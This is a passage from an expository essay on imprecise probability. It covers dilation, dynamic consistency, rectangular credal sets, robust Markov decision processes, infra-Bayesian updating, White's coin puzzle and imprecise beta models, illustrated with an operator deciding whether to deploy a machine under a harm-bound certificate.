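| Plan | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy whatever the alarm shows | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Deploy only after silence | $p - 0.0025$ | −0.0025 |
| Deploy only after an alarm | $0.0075 - p$ | −0.0025 |
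| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

An operator who picks a plan from this list and then follows it solves the problem in normal form, and deploys regardless of what the alarm shows. An operator who waits for the reading before comparing deploying with declining solves it in extensive form, and declines after either reading, so they never deploy. The two forms agree when there is a single probability distribution. They can differ here because each reading has its own worst distribution, which is also why Good's proof fails.

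Caution alone doesn't justify the reversal, because always deploying is worth 0.005 more than never deploying under every distribution in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, give a starker example, using an event that Seidenfeld devised. Its probability is exactly 1/2 before a coin toss and widens to 0.1–0.9 afterward, however the coin lands. Someone can bet on the event, winning or losing $1, or pay 50 cents to avoid the bet. Before the toss, the bet is worth $0, so they take it. After the toss, its worst-case value is −$0.80, so they pay the 50 cents.

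Pedersen and Wheeler report that Seidenfeld would give up choosing by the worst case rather than object to dilation. They also point out that a conditional probability can be a present judgment about what would hold if the alarm sounded, without committing the operator to adopt that probability after hearing it. An operator who wants to keep choosing by the worst case can therefore restore consistency by changing either the judgments made before the reading or the way they update after it.

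### Enlarging the set until it is rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, change the judgments made before the reading. Under their version of dynamic consistency, an option that is at least as good as another after every possible observation must also be at least as good beforehand. They prove that someone who always chooses by the worst case meets this requirement exactly when the credal set is rectangular and every member is updated by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one of its marginal distributions over observations with any of its conditional distributions after each observation.

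The alarm's credal set is not rectangular, because the probability of harm after an alarm, $x$, and the probability after silence, $y$, add up to 0.02 in every member. To build the smallest rectangular set that contains this one, we take all the values that each probability can have on its own and allow every combination:

$$0 \le x \le 0.02, \qquad 0 \le y \le 0.02, \qquad P(H) = 0.5x + 0.5y.$$

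The new set includes a distribution with $x = y = 0.02$ and another with $x = y = 0$, so the prior interval for the probability of harm is 0–0.02, the same as after either reading. Dilation has disappeared, but only because the upper bound was already 0.02 before the reading. The operator can't issue a certificate with a threshold of 0.015 and declines to deploy, both before and after the reading.

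The same thing happens with any rectangular set. Its harm bound satisfies

$$\overline{P}(H) = \max_{m} \sum_i m(B_i)\,\overline{P}(H \mid B_i),$$

where $m$ ranges over the marginal distributions of the observations. One distribution can now be the worst case after every observation at once, so the prior harm bound is an average of the later ones and can't be lower than all of them. The lower end behaves in the same way, so those observations can't dilate any event.

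The drawback is that the enlarged set contradicts what the operator knows. Long records established that the probability of harm is 0.01, yet the set now contains distributions in which harm is twice as common or never happens. Epstein and Schneider show that this can reverse a sensible choice, using a version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the original credal set puts the probability of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability exactly 2/3, while the probability of winning a bet on "red or green" may be as low as 1/2. Now suppose the bettor will first be told whether the drawn ball is green. The smallest rectangular set for this information allows the probability of red to be anything from 0.2 to 0.56, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. The worst case for "blue or green" falls to 4/9 while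 the worst case for "red or green" stays at 1/2, so "red or green" becomes the better bet.

Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency can be a questionable goal in such settings. In other settings, they defend the enlargement by distinguishing the distributions someone considers possible from the set that represents their choices. The larger set would then describe how the operator plans ahead rather than what the operator believes about the machine. This is reasonable for a theory of choice, but it changes the meaning of a certificate, because a harm bound of 0.02 would no longer be the highest probability the evidence allows.

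The enlargement also depends on which observations the operator expects to make. For the untested dial with ten equally likely positions, the prior bound in the smallest rectangular set is 0.1, the same as after any reading. With a hundred positions, it is 1. Fitting an uninformative instrument to the machine would therefore invalidate the certificate even before anyone read the instrument.

Sometimes rectangularity has no drawback because it matches what people know. Epstein and Schneider describe a random walk in which the probability of each upward step lies in a fixed interval, whatever has happened before. An engineer might similarly know only that the probability of harm on any day is between 0.005 and 0.015, and that it could vary from day to day in any way. The set of distributions that fit this knowledge is already rectangular, so the engineer doesn't need to add any to make it so.

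### Rectangular sets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards, depends heavily on this property. The usual model is a Markov decision process. In each state, the system chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A robust version replaces these transition probabilities with a set and maximizes the worst-case total reward. If the set is rectangular, meaning here that the transitions for each state and action can vary independently of the others, a Bellman equation gives the value $V(s)$ of each state:

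$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of transition distributions for state $s$ and action $a$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The equation breaks a long problem into single steps, each with its own worst case, as extensive-form choice does.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a weaker form of rectangularity, which requires independence only between states, is also enough for a version of this equation. Without at least this weaker form, a Bellman equation cannot hold for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. Sets that always have a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) that is optimal from every starting point must also be rectangular. Individual problems may be solvable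 without rectangularity, but there is no general guarantee. The general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets (*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025), so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

As with the alarm, using a rectangular set widens the bounds. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms whose floors have the same unknown friction. High friction causes accidents in one room and low friction in the other, so the accident probabilities are $0.02s$ and $0.02(1-s)$ for some unknown $s$ between 0 and 1. The expected number of accidents per trip is 0.02 whatever $s$ is. A rectangular set lets the friction differ between the rooms, which doubles the upper bound on the expected number of accidents to 0.04.

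Some recent work tries to avoid this. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies sets described indirectly through a model's parameters. These sets can be narrower and less conservative, and the paper shows that finding their worst case can still be feasible. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses a compromise from earlier research that requires rectangularity only for a smaller number of underlying factors. Transitions in different states can then remain linked, as they should for the robot, and the calculations stay manageable.

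### Letting the update depend on the plan

An operator can also keep the original credal set and follow the plan chosen before the reading. They would deploy even after an alarm because they had already decided to deploy whatever the reading showed. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, look for updating rules that keep such a plan the best choice. They require that, after an observation, the plan be at least as good as every available alternative that would have had the same consequences if the observation had not occurred.

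Their most inclusive rule first finds the members of the credal set under which the plan is still best after the observation. It then takes the lowest value that any of these members gives the plan after the observation. Finally, it keeps every member of the credal set that gives the plan at least that value and conditions those members by Bayes' rule.

After an alarm, deploying is worth $0.015 - 2p$ and declining is worth 0, so deploying is at least as good as declining when $p \le 0.0075$. The rule therefore keeps the members with $p$ in that range, and the probability of harm runs from 0 to 0.015. After silence, it keeps those with $p \ge 0.0025$, which gives the same range for the probability of harm. The operator can now deploy after either reading, although in the worst case deploying is only as good as declining. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can always preserve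 a strict preference for the plan.

The upper end of 0.015 comes from the gain, not from anything the alarm revealed. Other gains lead to other bounds:

| Gain from deploying | Best plan before the reading | Probability of harm after either reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | Never deploy | 0–0.02 |
| 0.012 | Always deploy | 0–0.012 |
| 0.015 | Always deploy | 0–0.015 |
| 0.018 | Always deploy | 0–0.018 |

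The rule removes exactly the distributions that would have made the operator abandon the plan. This is a sensible way to keep to a plan, but it makes the upper bound on the probability of harm useless as evidence of safety. If an operator has less to gain from deploying but still plans to deploy, the rule gives them a smaller upper bound.

This approach gives up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Hanany and Klibanoff show why with another urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. In the credal set, the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone must bet on black or red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, which has probability 1/3. If yellow pays as much as a winning bet, the best plan is to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has probability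 exactly 2/3. The best bet therefore depends on what yellow would have paid, even after the person learns that the ball isn't yellow.

Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, they face the same bets in both problems. Conditioning every member of the set on this news puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7, and comparing worst cases then favours black in both problems. To preserve both plans, the rule keeps only probabilities of black from 1/2 to 4/7 in one problem and from 4/9 to 1/2 in the other, so the choice still depends on what yellow would have paid, even though yellow has been ruled out.

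The two ranges share the value 1/2, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that no single updated probability works for both problems once they add a safe option that pays 19/36 of a winning bet if the ball is black or red. The best plans stay the same, but black must now have a probability of at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other. They prove more generally that no rule of this kind is consistent in every problem unless it depends on which options are available. With a single distribution, Bayes' rule is consistent in every problem and doesn't depend on the options. If a credal set is already rectangular for the observation, their most inclusive rule keeps every member and agrees with the generalized Bayes rule.

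### Carrying forward the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism makes this dependence on other possible histories explicit. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it for learning systems that are too small to contain an exact model of their surroundings. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* traces the framework to Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. Its hypotheses can be credal sets, which describe some features of the world and leave others open, and its agents judge each option by its worst case.

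To update consistently, the framework replaces each distribution with a pair $(m, b)$. The measure $m$ gives weights to outcomes, like a probability distribution, but the weights need not add up to 1. The number $b$ is a constant, at least 0, that records the value obtained on histories that did not occur. If $f$ gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, its worst-case value over a set of pairs is

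$$V(f) = \inf_{(m,b)} \left[\, m(f) + b \,\right],$$

where $m(f)$ is the sum of the utilities weighted by $m$. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which the weights always add up to 1 and $b$ is always 0. The full theory also requires the set to be closed and convex, scales it so that $V(0) = 0$ and $V(1) = 1$, and adds pairs that never change a worst case.

Now suppose that $E$ occurs, and let $g$ give the utilities that the plan would have produced if it had not. Write $f_E g$ for the function that equals $f$ on $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. The update changes each pair as follows:

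$$(m, b) \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{Z}\Big( m_E,\;\; b + m(0_E g) - V(0_E g) \Big), \qquad Z = V(1_E g) - V(0_E g).$$

Here $m_E$ keeps only the weights on $E$. The term $m(0_E g)$ is the value that this member gives to the histories outside $E$, and the update moves it into the constant. The remaining terms put the results back on a scale from 0 to 1. The new worst-case value of $f$ is

$$V(f \mid E) = \frac{V(f_E g) - V(0_E g)}{Z}.$$

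Before the observation, the plan "$f$ if $E$ occurs, and $g$ otherwise" has value $V(f_E g)$. The update subtracts the same number from every such value and divides by the same positive number, so the order of the values doesn't change and the best plan remains best. For a single distribution, $g$ cancels out and the formula reduces to ordinary conditional expectation. If $Z$ is 0, nothing that happens after $E$ affects the worst case, and the update is undefined.

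The alarm and silence provide a two-outcome case. Adding 0.985 to the operator's payoffs gives a utility of 1 for deploying without harm, 0 for deploying with harm and 0.985 for declining. Suppose the alarm sounds and the operator would have deployed after silence. The member with joint probability $p$ has weight $p$ on "alarm and harm" and $0.5 - p$ on "alarm without harm". It gives silence without harm a probability of $0.49 + p$, so this is the value it carries forward. The lowest such value is 0.49, and $Z$ is 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.5. After the update, the member gives harm a probability of $2p$ and has a constant of $2p$:

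| Joint probability $p$ | Probability of harm | Constant $b$ | Value of deploying | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.005 |

The worst-case value is 1 for deploying and 0.985 for declining, so the operator deploys, as planned. A distribution that makes harm likely after an alarm also makes it unlikely after silence, and the constant adds exactly that difference to the value under that distribution.

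The interval for harm still widens to 0–0.02. The update keeps the wider interval from reversing the decision, but it doesn't restore a certificate that requires the probability of harm after the reading to be no more than 0.015.

The answer also depends on $g$. Suppose the operator would have declined after silence. The value carried forward is then 0.4925 for every member, so the constants are all 0 after the update. Deploying has a worst-case value of 0.98 and declining is still worth 0.985, so the operator declines after the same alarm. This agrees with the table of plans, where deploying only after an alarm has a lower worst-case value than never deploying.

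*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* tests $g$ on two prior guesses about where a phone lies in a dark room. If $g$ is 0, the update is close to Bayes' rule and shrinks the guess that predicted the evidence badly. If $g$ is 1, the update enlarges that guess instead, and the essay raises the concern that a little noise could upset the conclusions. But a larger constant doesn't necessarily give a member more influence, because it makes that member less likely to be the worst case. Setting $g$ to 0 has its own problem, because a member that assigned the evidence a very low probability then gives every option a low value and can dominate the decision.

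For problems with many steps, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also considers decision processes with a credal set of transitions for each state and action. These processes have the advantages of rectangular sets. When the number of steps is finite, an algorithm finds an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. A system can also merge states whose detailed behaviour it can't model and still have a performance guarantee for the full process.

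### What an auditor can check

Suppose an auditor arrives just after the alarm has sounded and sees only the operator's current credal set. If the operator is infra-Bayesian, the auditor sees the probabilities but not the constants.

| Repair | Current interval for harm | Operator's choice | Does the interval explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | 0–0.02 | Decline | Yes |
| Plan-dependent updating | 0–0.015 | Deploy | Yes, but the plan determined the interval |
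| Infra-Bayesian update | 0–0.02 | Deploy | No |

With a rectangular set, the auditor can recompute the harm bound and the decision without knowing the past. But they can't tell whether the operator enlarged the set before the reading, because enlarging it doesn't change the possible probabilities of harm after an alarm. They need the original set to find out whether the earlier bound was 0.01 or 0.02, and whether it was consistent with the records.

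Plan-dependent updating is harder to audit because the choice follows from the updated interval as usual, and the auditor can't tell from the interval that the rule removed every probability above 0.015 to protect the plan. To discover this, they need the original set, the list of options and the plan. A plan that the operator recorded before looking at the reading would be much easier to check. The auditor could confirm from the original set that deploying after either reading has a total probability of harm of exactly 0.01, without relying on the updated interval.

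If the operator uses the infra-Bayesian update, an auditor who sees only the probabilities would think the operator had made a mistake. The constants explain the decision, but they are correct only if the operator would have deployed after silence. The auditor cannot confirm this from the day of the alarm, so they also need the operator's written policy or the logs from silent days.

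## Whether dilation counts against imprecise probability

All the repairs for dynamic inconsistency use a set of distributions to represent uncertainty. Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) argues that a rational person shouldn't have such a set. The argument links a fair coin to a question about which someone knows nothing.

### White's coin puzzle

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), Topey retells the puzzle with Jack and Mark. Jack has a coin that Mark knows to be fair. Jack knows whether a proposition $X$ is true, while Mark has no evidence either way. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other. He tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

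Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if $X$ is true. Suppose his credal set contains every probability for $X$ from 0 to 1, and every member treats the toss as independent of $X$. A member that gives $X$ probability $x$ then gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{"X" up}) = \frac{x/2}{x/2 + (1-x)/2} = x.$$

If "not X" lands up, the same calculation gives $1 - x$. Either way, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the vacuous interval.

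To turn this into an objection, write $C$ for Mark's credence, or degree of belief, before the toss and $C^+$ for his credence afterwards. Topey lists five statements that cannot all be true:

| Statement | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| $C(X) = [0,1]$ | Mark has no evidence about $X$ |
| $C(\text{heads}) = 1/2$ | Mark knows the coin is fair |
| $C^+(X) = C^+(\text{heads})$ | Mark has learned that both are true or both are false |
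| $C^+(X) = C(X)$ | The toss seems to tell Mark nothing about $X$ |
| $C^+(\text{heads}) = C(\text{heads})$ | The label seems to tell Mark nothing about how the coin landed |

White concludes that Mark should have had an exact credence in $X$ from the start. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, instead lets the credence in heads change. Topey quotes Joyce as calling the dilation "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities".

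White's main argument against letting the probability of heads change relies on the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires a person's present probability for a proposition to be $r$, conditional on their later probability being $r$. The principle has exceptions, such as someone who expects to lose information or to reason badly, but Mark expects neither. He knows that he will have the interval 0–1 for heads whichever label he sees. By Reflection, he should therefore have that interval before the toss, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair. The same reasoning rules out moving $X$ to 1/2 after the toss, because Mark would do that after seeing either label and so should have started there.

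### Exact credences move too

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the label is irrelevant to heads only if $X$ has a probability of exactly 1/2. If Mark has an exact credence of 0.7 in $X$, for example, his probability of heads becomes 0.7 after he sees "X" and 0.3 after he sees "not X". So White cannot rely on the intuition that writing on a fair coin makes no difference. The objection has to come from Reflection, which an exact credence of 0.7 satisfies because 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5, his initial probability of heads.

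Topey holds that any imprecision about $X$ leads to the same inconsistency, but this form of the argument works only for intervals centred on 1/2. If the interval for $X$ is 0.6–0.9, the interval for heads becomes 0.6–0.9 after "X" and 0.1–0.4 after "not X". Mark cannot predict which interval he will have, so Reflection doesn't apply without a further rule for averaging intervals.

### Joyce's reply and Topey's objections

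Joyce replies, in a 2010 paper that Topey quotes, that the two possible states after the toss are complementary, not identical. A member of Mark's set that gives $X$ probability 0.8 gives heads 0.8 after "X" and 0.2 after "not X". Another member, which gives $X$ probability 0.2, does the reverse. The two intervals are the same, but Mark is not bound to reach any single opinion about heads, so Reflection does not apply.

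Topey accepts the calculation but doubts that the difference between Mark's states after the two labels matters. In one state Mark believes that heads goes with $X$, and in the other that it goes with "not X", but Reflection often applies to people who don't know everything about their future state. In Topey's example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. He gives Amanda a probability of 0.3 of having been there, and Becky and Carl 0.7 each. Jill promises to tell him either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that this is true of Amanda and Carl. Topey calculates that Mark's probability for Amanda will be 0.5 after either message, and concludes that he should move to 0.5 now, even though his beliefs about Becky and Carl will depend on which message he gets.

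The example's figure of 0.5 ignores how Jill chooses between the statements when both are true, a flaw familiar from the three prisoners problem. If the guests came independently, and Mark learns from the promise only that at least one of the statements is true, the promise raises the probability for Amanda from 0.3 to 0.43. Jill's two possible messages must then leave it at 0.43 on average, so it can't be 0.5 in both cases.

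Better examples could still support Topey's general point about exact credences, because Reflection follows from the law of total probability when credences are exact. Topey asks what could make imprecise credences special, and the answer seems to be that the ends of an interval need not obey that law.

Mark also avoids sure loss, because after the toss there is no price strictly between 0 and 1 at which he must buy or sell a ticket on heads. If he applied Reflection to intervals, he would have to start with the interval 0–1 for heads, which is the enlargement that makes a credal set rectangular. Painting a fair coin and adding two labels would then be enough to make its chances unknown.

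In Topey's second argument, after "X" lands facing up, Mark's credence in heads equals his credence in $X$, and after "not X" lands facing up, it equals his credence in "not X". If the toss changes neither his credence in $X$ nor his credence in "not X", Joyce can say that the two possible credences in heads after the toss differ only if Mark's credences in $X$ and "not X" differed from the start. But Mark has the same evidence for $X$ and "not X", since he has no evidence for either.

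Joyce could accept this conclusion, because the two credences differ in a way that the intervals don't show. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if $X$ is true and another pays 1 if $X$ is false. Together they have an expected value of exactly 1 under every member of the set, while the expected value of two tickets on $X$ can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on the member. With a fair coin, a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails have the same expected value as two tickets on heads. So Topey's analogy with heads and tails, whose credences are plainly equal, doesn't hold. The drawback of this reply is that two propositions have the same credence in this strict sense only if every member gives them equal probabilities.

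Joyce's reply therefore seems to work against Reflection, but only for someone who keeps the whole credal set. A certificate records only whether the upper end of one interval is below a threshold, so it omits everything that distinguishes the two results.

### Whether the label is irrelevant

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. In their version, a second coin with an unknown bias replaces $X$, and someone announces whether the two coins match. They agree with Joyce that the first toss and the announcement are dependent, since the probability of heads given a match equals the second coin's bias. But they agree with White that the announcement can be irrelevant to the first toss. In their view, White wrongly assumes that irrelevance requires stochastic independence, and Joyce wrongly assumes that dependence forces the interval to widen.

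Dependence and irrelevance can indeed go together, as they did for the three engineers who disagreed about whether an alarm was useful. But this requires an interval with some width, within which individual members can move without changing its ends. In White's puzzle the prior probability of heads is exactly 1/2. For the interval to stay the same, every member must still give heads 1/2 after either announcement, which makes the announcement and the first toss independent under every member. It also fixes the probability that the second coin lands heads, which happens if the coins match and the first is heads, or if they differ and the first is tails. If $M$ is a match, that probability is

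$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - P(M)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So no single credal set can both make the announcement irrelevant and leave the second coin's bias open. Pedersen and Wheeler use one set of joint distributions to predict the first toss from the announcement and a different set to predict the announcement from the first toss. Using two sets is a way of deciding to ignore the announcement, not a result of conditioning on it.

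They defend the decision with a bet that Clark Glymour suggested. Each time the coins match, someone guesses how the first coin landed, winning €1 if right and losing €1 if wrong. If the second coin lands heads one time in five, a guesser who always says "heads" loses an average of 60 cents per match. A guesser who tosses another fair coin to choose each answer breaks even on average, whatever the second coin's bias. But random guessing breaks even on any yes-or-no question at these stakes. Someone who tosses a fair coin to guess whether a machine has a dangerous fault will also be right half the time, but that doesn't make the probability of a fault 1/2.

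Pedersen and Wheeler's argument is stronger for Walley's two tosses, where nobody knows how the first affects the second. They call dilation reasonable there because it reflects a possible connection that the model does not rule out. The untested alarm is the same kind of case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Casper Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggested in 2015 that dilation seems strange because Mark conditions on a biconditional (a statement of the form "heads if and only if $X$"), which gives unintuitive results even with exact probabilities. The earlier example supports this, since it is also surprising that a label can move a fair coin's probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

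An ordinary case with the same arithmetic seems less strange. A stranger looks at a fair coin and says "heads". If strangers like this tell the truth seven times in ten, however the coin lands, the probability of heads becomes 0.7. If we have no idea how often they tell the truth, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the stranger says "heads" or "tails". "X" facing up corresponds to the stranger's "heads", and the truth of $X$ corresponds to the stranger's honesty. In the stranger's case it is no longer obvious that the message is irrelevant, though some people would still prefer to ignore it and stay at 1/2, as many of Shishkin and Ortoleva's subjects seem to have done with a similar message.

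The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this explanation covers every case of dilation. It doesn't cover the untested alarm, because "the alarm sounded" is not a biconditional. But that case needs the explanation less, since few people would assume that an alarm is irrelevant to harm.

### Changing the rule or restricting the sets

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* (2014), Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation: changing how a credal set responds to evidence, and allowing only credal sets that don't dilate.

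Most of the alternative rules described earlier don't help Mark. Every member of his set gives each label a probability of 1/2, so Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and maximum-likelihood updating all give the same interval as the generalized Bayes rule. Dempster's rule keeps heads at 1/2 if the model leaves open whether the toss is connected to $X$, as in the boxer and coin example. But it then moves $X$ from the vacuous interval to exactly 1/2 after either label. Mark could have predicted this change before the toss, so his opinion about $X$ now violates Reflection instead of his opinion about heads.

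Restricting the sets is no easier. Jack's trick makes the probability of heads dilate whenever the interval for $X$ has 1/2 strictly inside it, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorem about added coins shows that ruling out all dilation would mean giving up all imprecision. Topey reports a milder proposal from Scott Sturgeon, based on the principle of indifference. The principle gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, and it could reduce an interval that is symmetrical around one value to that value. Mark would then give $X$ exactly 1/2, and heads would stay at 1/2.

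But the proposal fails if the evidence is even slightly lopsided. An interval of 0.05–0.95 for $X$ would collapse to 0.5, whereas 0.05–0.90 would stay unchanged, and the probability of heads would then dilate to 0.05–0.90 or 0.10–0.95. Like the proxy rule, the principle depends on how someone lists the possibilities.

If dilation can't be avoided, its effect on the value of evidence remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that part of Good's theorem still holds for credal sets. The theorem clearly holds for each member of a set taken alone, as in the example of the untested alarm.

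### Estimates and betting prices

The meaning of an interval determines how troubling it is that the interval will certainly widen. The interval may be an estimate of a correct but unknown probability. If the evidence doesn't warrant an exact probability, we can still interpret the ends of the interval as prices for bets, as Walley did.

The probabilities of harm before and after an alarm are different quantities. For the untested alarm, 0.01 describes all days and 0–0.02 describes days when the alarm sounds, so both can be correct. Widening looks worse when the quantity stays the same, as when an engineer estimates the length of a beam. An engineer who knew that another measurement would make the estimate less precise, whatever the result, would ignore the measurement.

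If the ends of the interval are prices, the operator is at first willing to sell a ticket that pays 1 on harm for anything above 0.01, and to buy one for anything below 0.01. After either reading, they will sell only above 0.02 and won't buy at any positive price. They decline bets they would once have accepted, but they face no sure loss. Gong and Meng ask how knowing something can be worse than useless, and they trace such results to missing information about how events are related. If the ends are prices, the operator's extra caution reflects that missing information.

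A harm bound that serves as a threshold for action resembles a selling price. Someone who deploys a machine collects the gain and bears the loss if harm occurs, so if the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.02, they want a larger gain for the same exposure. If they can decline to deploy it, they lose at most the gain they give up because of the widening.

In many safety decisions, however, nobody can decline to bet. Suppose the machine controls the cooling of a chemical plant, and shutting it down causes harm with probability exactly 0.012. Before the reading, running the machine is safer, because its probability of harm is 0.01. After either reading, the upper bound on that probability is 0.02, so an operator who compares upper bounds shuts the machine down. Shutting it down every day would cause harm on about 120 days in 10,000, while always running it would cause harm on about 100, and both figures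 are the same for every member of the credal set. A certificate with a threshold of 0.015 would lead to the same mistake, because the threshold doesn't account for the risk of shutting down.

### What still favours exact probabilities

Someone with an exact probability can represent ignorance about the alarm by spreading belief over the joint probability $p$ of harm and an alarm, which lies between 0 and 0.01. A uniform spread gives $p$ an average of 0.005, so the probability of harm stays at 0.01 whether or not the alarm sounds. There is no dilation, the certificate with a threshold of 0.015 holds, and Good's theorem applies.

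Like Kyburg's policy, this gives the same probability of harm today whether the alarm is untested or tests have shown it to be unrelated to harm. The two cases differ in how that probability responds to further evidence. If harm occurs on a day when the untested alarm sounds, and the days are independent given $p$, larger values of $p$ become more likely and the average of $p$ rises to 0.0067. The probability of harm on the next day with an alarm is then about 0.013, whereas it would still be 0.01 for an alarm known to be unrelated to harm. So someone who uses exact probabilities can still represent how little they know, provided that they keep the distribution over $p$.

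Exact probabilities also avoid a problem that Elga raises in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010) against the view, held by Joyce and Levi, that unspecific evidence calls for imprecise credences. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. If heads has an exact probability $h$, the bets are worth $15 - 25h$ and $25h - 10$, which add up to 5, so at least one is worth taking. If heads has the interval 0–1 instead, each bet has a worst-case value of −10, and someone who judges them separately by the worst case refuses both. Elga originally argued that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both. Others found one that does, as he acknowledged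 in an erratum, but the encyclopedia reports that their rule has counterintuitive results in other problems.

Dilation also weakens one of the original reasons for using credal sets, which is that a wide interval can show how little evidence there is. Conflicting witnesses were already one counterexample. Mark is another, because his interval is wider after the toss even though he has more evidence.

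### Why dilation may be worth accepting

The case for exact probabilities depends on how the analyst chooses the distribution over $p$. The uniform distribution gives a probability of harm of 0.01 after an alarm. Another analyst might choose a distribution with an average $p$ of 0.009, because manufacturers build alarms to warn of danger. The probability of harm would then be 0.018 after an alarm and 0.002 after silence, and the certificate would fail whenever the alarm sounded. Both distributions are consistent with the long records of harm and the bench test of the alarm. Neither analyst has data on how often the alarm sounds on days when harm occurs, so whether the certificate holds after an alarm depends on an untested assumption.

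An analyst with a credal set can compute the bound without making that assumption. The interval can be too wide to act on, as in the chemical plant example, but then the operator can compare whole plans under every member of the set instead of reacting to the upper end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a related defence that uses a group of people. Suppose each has an exact credence in $X$ and they all agree that Jack's coin is fair. When they see the label, each updates by Bayes' rule and their opinions about heads spread out. None of them has reasoned badly, and White's argument doesn't show that any of them should have started with a different credence. If an individual can be undecided among the same opinions, as Levi thought, it is no more irrational for that person's interval to widen than for the group to disagree.

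## Failure rates learned from repeated tests

The untested alarm gives a single reading, and the operator knows nothing that connects it with harm. Engineers more often repeat the same test many times and count the failures. Whether the interval for the failure rate shrinks as trials accumulate depends on which distributions the credal set contained before testing began.

### Prior sets of fixed strength

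Let $\theta$ be the unknown probability that a system fails in any one trial. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean $t$ is the probability of failure in the next trial, and its strength $s$ acts like a number of earlier trials. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, Bayes' rule changes the mean to $(st + k)/(s + n)$.

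The imprecise beta model fixes $s$ and includes every mean strictly between 0 and 1. The interval for a failure in the next trial therefore starts as 0 to 1, and after $n$ trials it is

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \;\text{ to }\; \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

The interval's width is $s/(n+s)$, so every trial narrows it. With $s = 2$, 998 trials without a failure give an interval from 0 to 0.002. A failure in the next trial would raise it to about 0.001–0.003 and narrow it very slightly.

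This is consistent with the theorem that a vacuous interval stays vacuous under the generalized Bayes rule, because the theorem requires evidence with a positive lower probability. A success has lower probability 0 here, since the prior means come arbitrarily close to 1. For example, a prior with a mean of 0.999 gives the first success a probability of only 0.001, and one success lowers its mean to 0.666.

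The interval can narrow only because the model limits the strength. A set with every strength and every mean would keep the interval at 0 to 1 forever, since it would always contain priors strong enough to be almost unaffected by the trials so far. The harm bound is also almost proportional to $s$. After 998 clean trials, it is 0.001 for $s = 1$ and 0.0099 for $s = 10$. Walley, who developed the model, favoured values of 1 or 2.

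The imprecise Dirichlet model extends the same idea to more than two outcomes. An outcome that has occurred $k_i$ times in $n$ trials gets the interval from $k_i/(n+s)$ to $(k_i+s)/(n+s)$, however the analyst divides up the other outcomes. With a uniform prior, the probability depends on that division. After eight trials without harm, a uniform prior gives harm a probability of 1/10 if the only outcomes are "harm" and "safe", but 1/12 if the analyst lists four outcomes. The imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ gives 0 to 0.2 in both cases.

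### Trials that share one failure rate

The beta model avoids dilation for a reason that applies to any set of priors for $\theta$, provided that the trials are independent once $\theta$ is known. Under every prior, the probability that a second trial fails after the first has failed is

$$\frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]} = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]} \;\ge\; E[\theta].$$

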